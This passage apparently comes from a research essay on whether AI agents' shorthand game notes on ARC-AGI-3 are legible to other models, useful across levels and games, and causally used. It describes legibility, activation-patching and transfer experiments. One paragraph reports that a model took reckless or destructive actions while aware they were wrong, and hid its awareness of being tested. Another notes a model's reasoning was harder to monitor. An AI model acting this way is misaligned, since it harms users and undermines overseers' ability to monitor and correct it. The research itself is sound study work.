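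Another model cannot always continue the work from text that a person can follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave two much smaller models the beginning of each piece and asked them to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings and averaged the results over the problems that all 12 larger models had solved.

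GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked 11th in usefulness to the smaller models. Emmons and colleagues had rated the same model's reasoning 99.7% for legibility. Its text was evidently easy to follow but skipped steps that a weaker reader needed. A compact game note could have the same problem. But Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the three or four most accurate models, ranked first in usefulness. Across all the models, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39.

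The same procedure would work for the fresh-agent test. Researchers could give another agent the notes from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a level and count the actions it needs to finish. They should test both a strong model and a weak one, since the strong one might fill in steps missing from the notes without anyone noticing.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered to the outcome, then tests whether a reader could tell this from the text. The text revealed the important steps reasonably well in incorrect answers but hardly at all in correct ones. If the same holds for games, ARC Prize's audit was the easier task, because it dealt mainly with failed runs. Astra's published notes come from runs that had got much further, so it may be harder to tell which lines made the difference.

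Good performance does not guarantee readable reasoning either. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training small models on mathematics in several ways, some of which produced high accuracy but nonsensical text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The editing test would also be less informative under the Provider Adapter harness. If a researcher swapped the coordinates in the control map, the agent's behavior might not change, because the retained hidden reasoning would still contain the original coordinates. Results from the Standard harness might not apply to the runs in which Astra scored close to 100%.

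### Checking the notes against internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers who can read them have evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while working for a user, and that analyses of its internals indicated it was aware these actions were wrong. Anthropic also found that the model was sometimes aware that someone might be testing or grading it without saying so.

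For the control map, a useful check would show whether the click depends on the note. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes a method that researchers could adapt. They run a model with and without its written reasoning. They then take activations from the run without reasoning and insert them into the other run at the positions of the reasoning text. For notes, the effect on a particular click would be

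log P(click | original activations) − log P(click | replaced activations)

where P is the probability that the model chooses that click. Suppose the original probability of clicking on (59,11) is 80%. If it falls to 20% after the replacement, the difference is log 4, or about 1.4 using natural logarithms. Researchers would compare this with the effect of replacing the same number of activations at other, randomly chosen positions. A much larger effect at the control map would be good evidence that Astra was using it.

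*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tested which internal features affect a model's answer by switching off selected features and measuring how the answer changed. A feature is a pattern of activation linked to a particular concept. Nearly all of the effect came from features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned in writing, while features active only during the written reasoning added nothing. Someone reading only the text could not have reliably told which concepts mattered to the answer.

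Activations could therefore provide a check on an agent's notes, but this would be difficult in a new game because there is no ready-made feature for "mechanism 14". Researchers would have to record the model's activations in many situations where the mechanism had different lengths, then look for a pattern that changed with the length. Such a pattern would show that the model represents the length, but not that it uses this information to choose a click. To test that, they would need to alter the pattern and watch the next action, as they would with a written note.

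Only people with access to a model's internals can do any of this, which for Astra and Opus 5 mostly means the companies that built them. Outside researchers could start with an open model such as the one in The Duck. They could change one coordinate in its notes, observe the next click and examine the activations in the same run.

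## Tests of transfer to new levels, new games and other models

The claim that a notation helps an agent generalise can mean that rules noted on one level help on the next, that agents writing such notations do better on games they have never seen, or that one model's notes help another model.

To test transfer to new levels, researchers could wipe the notes at the end of a level in half the runs and count the actions the agent needs on the next one. To test transfer to new games, they could run one model with and without the notation on games made after its training. To test transfer to other models, they could give one model its own notes, another model's notes, or unrelated text of equal length. Adding a plain-English version of the notes to each test would show whether their form matters or only their content.

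### From one level to the next

*VISTA* (2026) explains that the levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game share their mechanics, while later levels add objects, layouts or constraints. *Tycho* (2026) gives an example from the game tr87, where panels at the top of the screen encode rules for rewriting symbols. The first three levels establish the symbols and the basic rules. Level 4 adds two-stage inference, and level 5 lets the player edit the panels. The agent then has to combine these two ideas without any new control, so an agent that had forgotten level 4 would have to rediscover two-stage inference.

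Carrying everything forward can also do harm, as when Claude Opus 4.7 took a false rule from the first level of ka59 into the second. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* tracks what agents kept across 689 level changes in seven runs. The agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a change. Only 33 of the 630 calls from one script to another were to a script from an earlier level.

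Agents often carried the rules of a game over into a new script. In su15, the agent's simulator for level 6 kept five functions from level 5 that encoded the game's rules and replaced four that described the old layout. Agents only added to their text notes, however, and they settled contradictions by consulting the complete log. The most damaging mistake was a number that was correct on one level but wrong on the next. An agent fixed this by making the number an input that it had to supply each time.

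Astra's `14+=(59,11)` carries a similar risk. Mechanism 14 may have a control that lengthens it throughout the game, but the control's position may change. Astra labelled its state line `L8`, which identifies the level, but the published control map has no such label. A safer version would keep `14+` and leave the coordinates blank at the start of each level.

According to ARC Prize, Astra at maximum effort under the Provider Adapter harness finished 96.0% of levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, and its average saving per level was 51.7%. Most of this margin is not reflected in the official score, which is capped at 1.15 per level. Without the cap, an agent that needs 48.3% of the baseline actions would earn (1/0.483)² ≈ 4.3 for the level. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish humans from AI.

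These counts are weak evidence about the notes, because the Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and compacted the older record. So on level 5, Astra could have used a rule it had never written in a visible note. Counts from the Standard harness would be more informative, but ARC Prize doesn't report them.

People also remember earlier levels, so the human baseline doesn't show how an agent without notes would perform. Astra may have beaten it by exploring more efficiently on every level. Astra has no earlier notes to draw on in level 1, so a useful first check would be whether its lead grows on later levels. If it used half as many actions as people on both level 1 and level 6, its notes would have given it no visible advantage over human memory.

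Other kinds of memory have produced similar efficiency, so it evidently doesn't depend on Astra's shorthand. *Schema* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, writing each game's rules as a program, used 57% of the human action total on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol used 59% in Rodionov's text-only condition. Both figures are totals over all levels, so they can't be used to rank these models against Astra.

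*Algebraic World Model* (2026) comes closer to testing the rules themselves. Claude Opus 5 played the 25 public games and ended with 283 executable rules, a median of 10 per game. The researchers froze these rules and applied them to new sequences of moves in the same games, and the rules accepted every valid move. Rules that allowed anything would also have passed this test, so it matters that the rules rejected the result when the researchers changed ft09 to make each click alter 110 or 146 cells instead of 38.

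Opus 5's rules therefore covered moves it had never made. But these were its final rules, so the test doesn't show whether the rules from level 3 would have worked on level 4. Researchers could find out by freezing the rules at the end of each level and testing them on the next.

### From familiar games to unfamiliar ones

Most of the evidence on unfamiliar games comes from Guanghan Ning's Witness, in which the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3. As mentioned earlier, Opus 5 gained much less over Opus 4.8 in these results than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one unusual game.

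Ning thought this pattern fitted training on puzzles of the same genre, though he said one couldn't identify the training data from Witness. Greg Kamradt thought reasoning might still have improved more broadly, and that judging how broadly would take detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks. Ning later accepted that there was some broader gain. He compared the pattern with coding, where models first mastered the prominent benchmarks and later handled a wider range of work.

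The fuller account by Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, covers 17 private games with 20 levels each. It doesn't include the figure of 43.4. On the first five levels, the scores were 36.4 for Fable 5, 30.6 for Opus 5, 27.6 for Astra, 24.6 for Kimi K3 and 22.8 for Opus 4.8. These scores use the ARC-AGI-3 formula with a different human baseline.

The size of Opus 5's gain depends heavily on the levels and the harness. The last row of the table gives the official ARC-AGI-3 scores from ARC Prize.

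| Test | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness, first five levels | 30.6 | 22.8 | 1.3 |
| … with raw grids instead of labelled text boards | 30.3 | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| … with a minimal harness like that of ARC-AGI-3 | 11.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Witness, all 20 levels | 9.4 | 1.8 | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 30.2 | 1.5 | 20 |

ARC-AGI-3 scores whole games, so it is fairer to compare its gain with the fivefold gain over all 20 Witness levels than with the 1.3-fold gain over the first five. Opus 5 may also have been at a disadvantage on Witness, where it had a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply while Opus 4.8 ran at maximum effort. These differences in measurement explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks. Training on similar puzzles could explain the rest, although ratios to a score as low as 1.5% are unstable.

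Such training can improve a model's reasoning beyond the puzzles it practised on. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 22 puzzle games by rewarding it for each level it solved. Its score on private games that shared no rules with the training games rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) across four outside tests of discovery, such as working out ciphers. These gains are small, and a 9-billion-parameter model gained nothing from the same training, but they suggest that Ning and Kamradt could both be right about Opus 5.

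Results on Witness can't show whether notations contributed. The harness displays the board, the path so far and recent attempts on every turn, so an agent has little state to record. The prompt also specifies one-sentence rules, with a maximum of 15, so a model has little reason to invent a shorthand. Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness, but slightly lower on the first five levels of Witness. Over all 20 levels Astra was slightly ahead, with 11.3 against 9.4, and it completed 10 of its 85 runs while Opus 5 completed 2. The later levels use larger grids and depend more on planning under rules the player already knows, so Astra's strength there could come from tracking and planning rather than from discovering rules.

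Ning and colleagues' software can generate new games, so a direct test would be feasible. Researchers could hide the path and the recent attempts, then have Astra play some runs with shorthand and others with English notes.

### From one model to another

The largest reported gain from sharing notes comes from the software vendor Agno. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 alone and 96.42 with manuals written by GPT-5.6. Grok 4.6 rose from 37.40 to 89.31. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 rose from 7.92 to 83.46 in a run that had not finished.

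GPT-5.6 wrote a separate manual for each of the 25 public games, and the other models then played the same games. The published sample explains in plain English, for example, that clicking a red block reverses gravity once and that the purple hazards cannot be removed. Agno's result is therefore about passing on knowledge, with no sign of an invented notation.

The manuals also contained facts about particular levels. One note in the sample corrects an earlier claim about a hazard on level 6. GPT-5.6 described a diagonal that it crossed in 18 clicks, and Gemini crossed it in 7 after reading the description. Bedi argues that the models weren't replaying stored solutions, because Gemini still got stuck on level 6 of lf52, the game with the most documentation. But this shows only that the lf52 manual didn't give Gemini a solution it could follow to the end. The other 24 manuals might have contained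 usable routes.

The score of 96.42 is the better of two runs; the other scored 88.78. Even the lower score is far above 37.33, so luck can't explain the gain. But Agno reports no run in which Gemini used its own manual, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5.6's better notes and how much from having any record of an earlier attempt. Bedi acknowledges that the private games are harder and different. His follow-up, *Learning Machines* (2026), describes a learning agent as one that does better the next time it attempts "the same task".

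A fair test would hold back some levels. GPT-5.6 could write its manual on levels 1 to 3, and Gemini would then start at level 4 with that manual, a manual it wrote itself, or general advice of the same length. Removing coordinates and routes from some copies would show whether any benefit came from the manual's rules or from its solutions to specific levels.

*EconSkills* (2026) makes a similar distinction with agents that look up economic data on websites. On new variants of earlier tasks, the agents succeeded in 41.0% of runs without help and 49.3% with a set of instructions extracted from earlier work. The instructions turned 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce. With the raw record of one earlier solution, the agents succeeded in only 7.0% of runs, so a stored solution can evidently be worse than no help when the details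 of a task change.

Several studies have exchanged notes between models, and the reader usually benefits:

- In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 17.0% with its own and 28.9% with those of Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes. Some of these gains came on tasks that the writer had already solved, much as in Agno's runs.
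- In *Work2Skill* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 15 of 64 computer tasks without guidance, 25 with guidance written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B and 31 with its own. Qwen completed 4 without guidance, 8 with its own and 9 with GPT-5.5's.
- *SkillGen* (2026) compares 120 pairings of writer and reader. In 70% of them the reader did at least as well as without the notes, and in 42% it gained more than 5 points. The first figure flatters the method, because it includes notes that the system had already withdrawn and replaced with ones that do nothing.

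*MemCollab* (2026) reports that giving one model's memory directly to another can lower performance, because the memory mixes reusable knowledge with the first model's biases. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that other models' memories helped coding agents, but less than their own did.

Omissions in the notes seem to be a common problem. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, report that instructions which greatly help a strong model may do little for a weak one or even harm it. They suggest that the strong model fills in missing steps. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) gives an example from robot tasks, using notes that Astra itself used. Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate when it read them. But Astra always closed the gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so its notes never mentioned this, and other models didn't pick up the habit.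 A game shorthand as terse as `rotate=(49,18)` omits even more.

The most careful test of whether models can use each other's notes is *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026). Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each recorded 48 invented histories, then answered questions from both sets of records. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. With free-form notes, switching to the other model's notes raised accuracy by 9.9 points for one model and lowered it by 13.3 for the other. When the notes used a fixed set of fields, switching changed accuracy by only 0.04 points.

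The model that writes the notes probably accounts for most of this asymmetry. In an early check, Qwen's notes retained 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's retained 64.5%. Goyal and Ray attribute 80% of the notes' shortfall to information lost during writing. The gain and the loss partly offset each other, so the planned test found no average penalty above 5 points. The fixed fields also came with a larger store and a different lookup method, so the format alone may not explain their stability. A self-invented shorthand resembles the free-form notes because the writer decides what to keep, but it adds the risk that the reader misinterprets a symbol.

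To measure how much a strong reader can gain from plain English, Ning and colleagues wrote out the true rules of eight games and compared them with equally long general advice that gave away none of the rules. The scores cover the first five levels.

| Model | No extra text | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| … after training on puzzle games | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
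| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |

Opus 5 and Astra scored close to the maximum once they had the right rules, so a better notation could hardly have helped them further on these levels. Their main difficulty was discovering the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports a similar but much smaller test in which Gemini beat 7 of 8 levels with the rules and 2 without them. But the untrained Qwen model gained almost nothing, so correct notes help only a model that can act on them.

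Of the three kinds of transfer, only sharing notes between models has been tested in controlled experiments, and nearly all of these used English notes, written instructions or fixed fields. The exception is CLSR, in which Qwen3-8B scored 5 points lower on competition mathematics when it used languages invented by a smaller model than when it used its own. For new levels and unfamiliar games, there seems to be no published run that changes only the notation.
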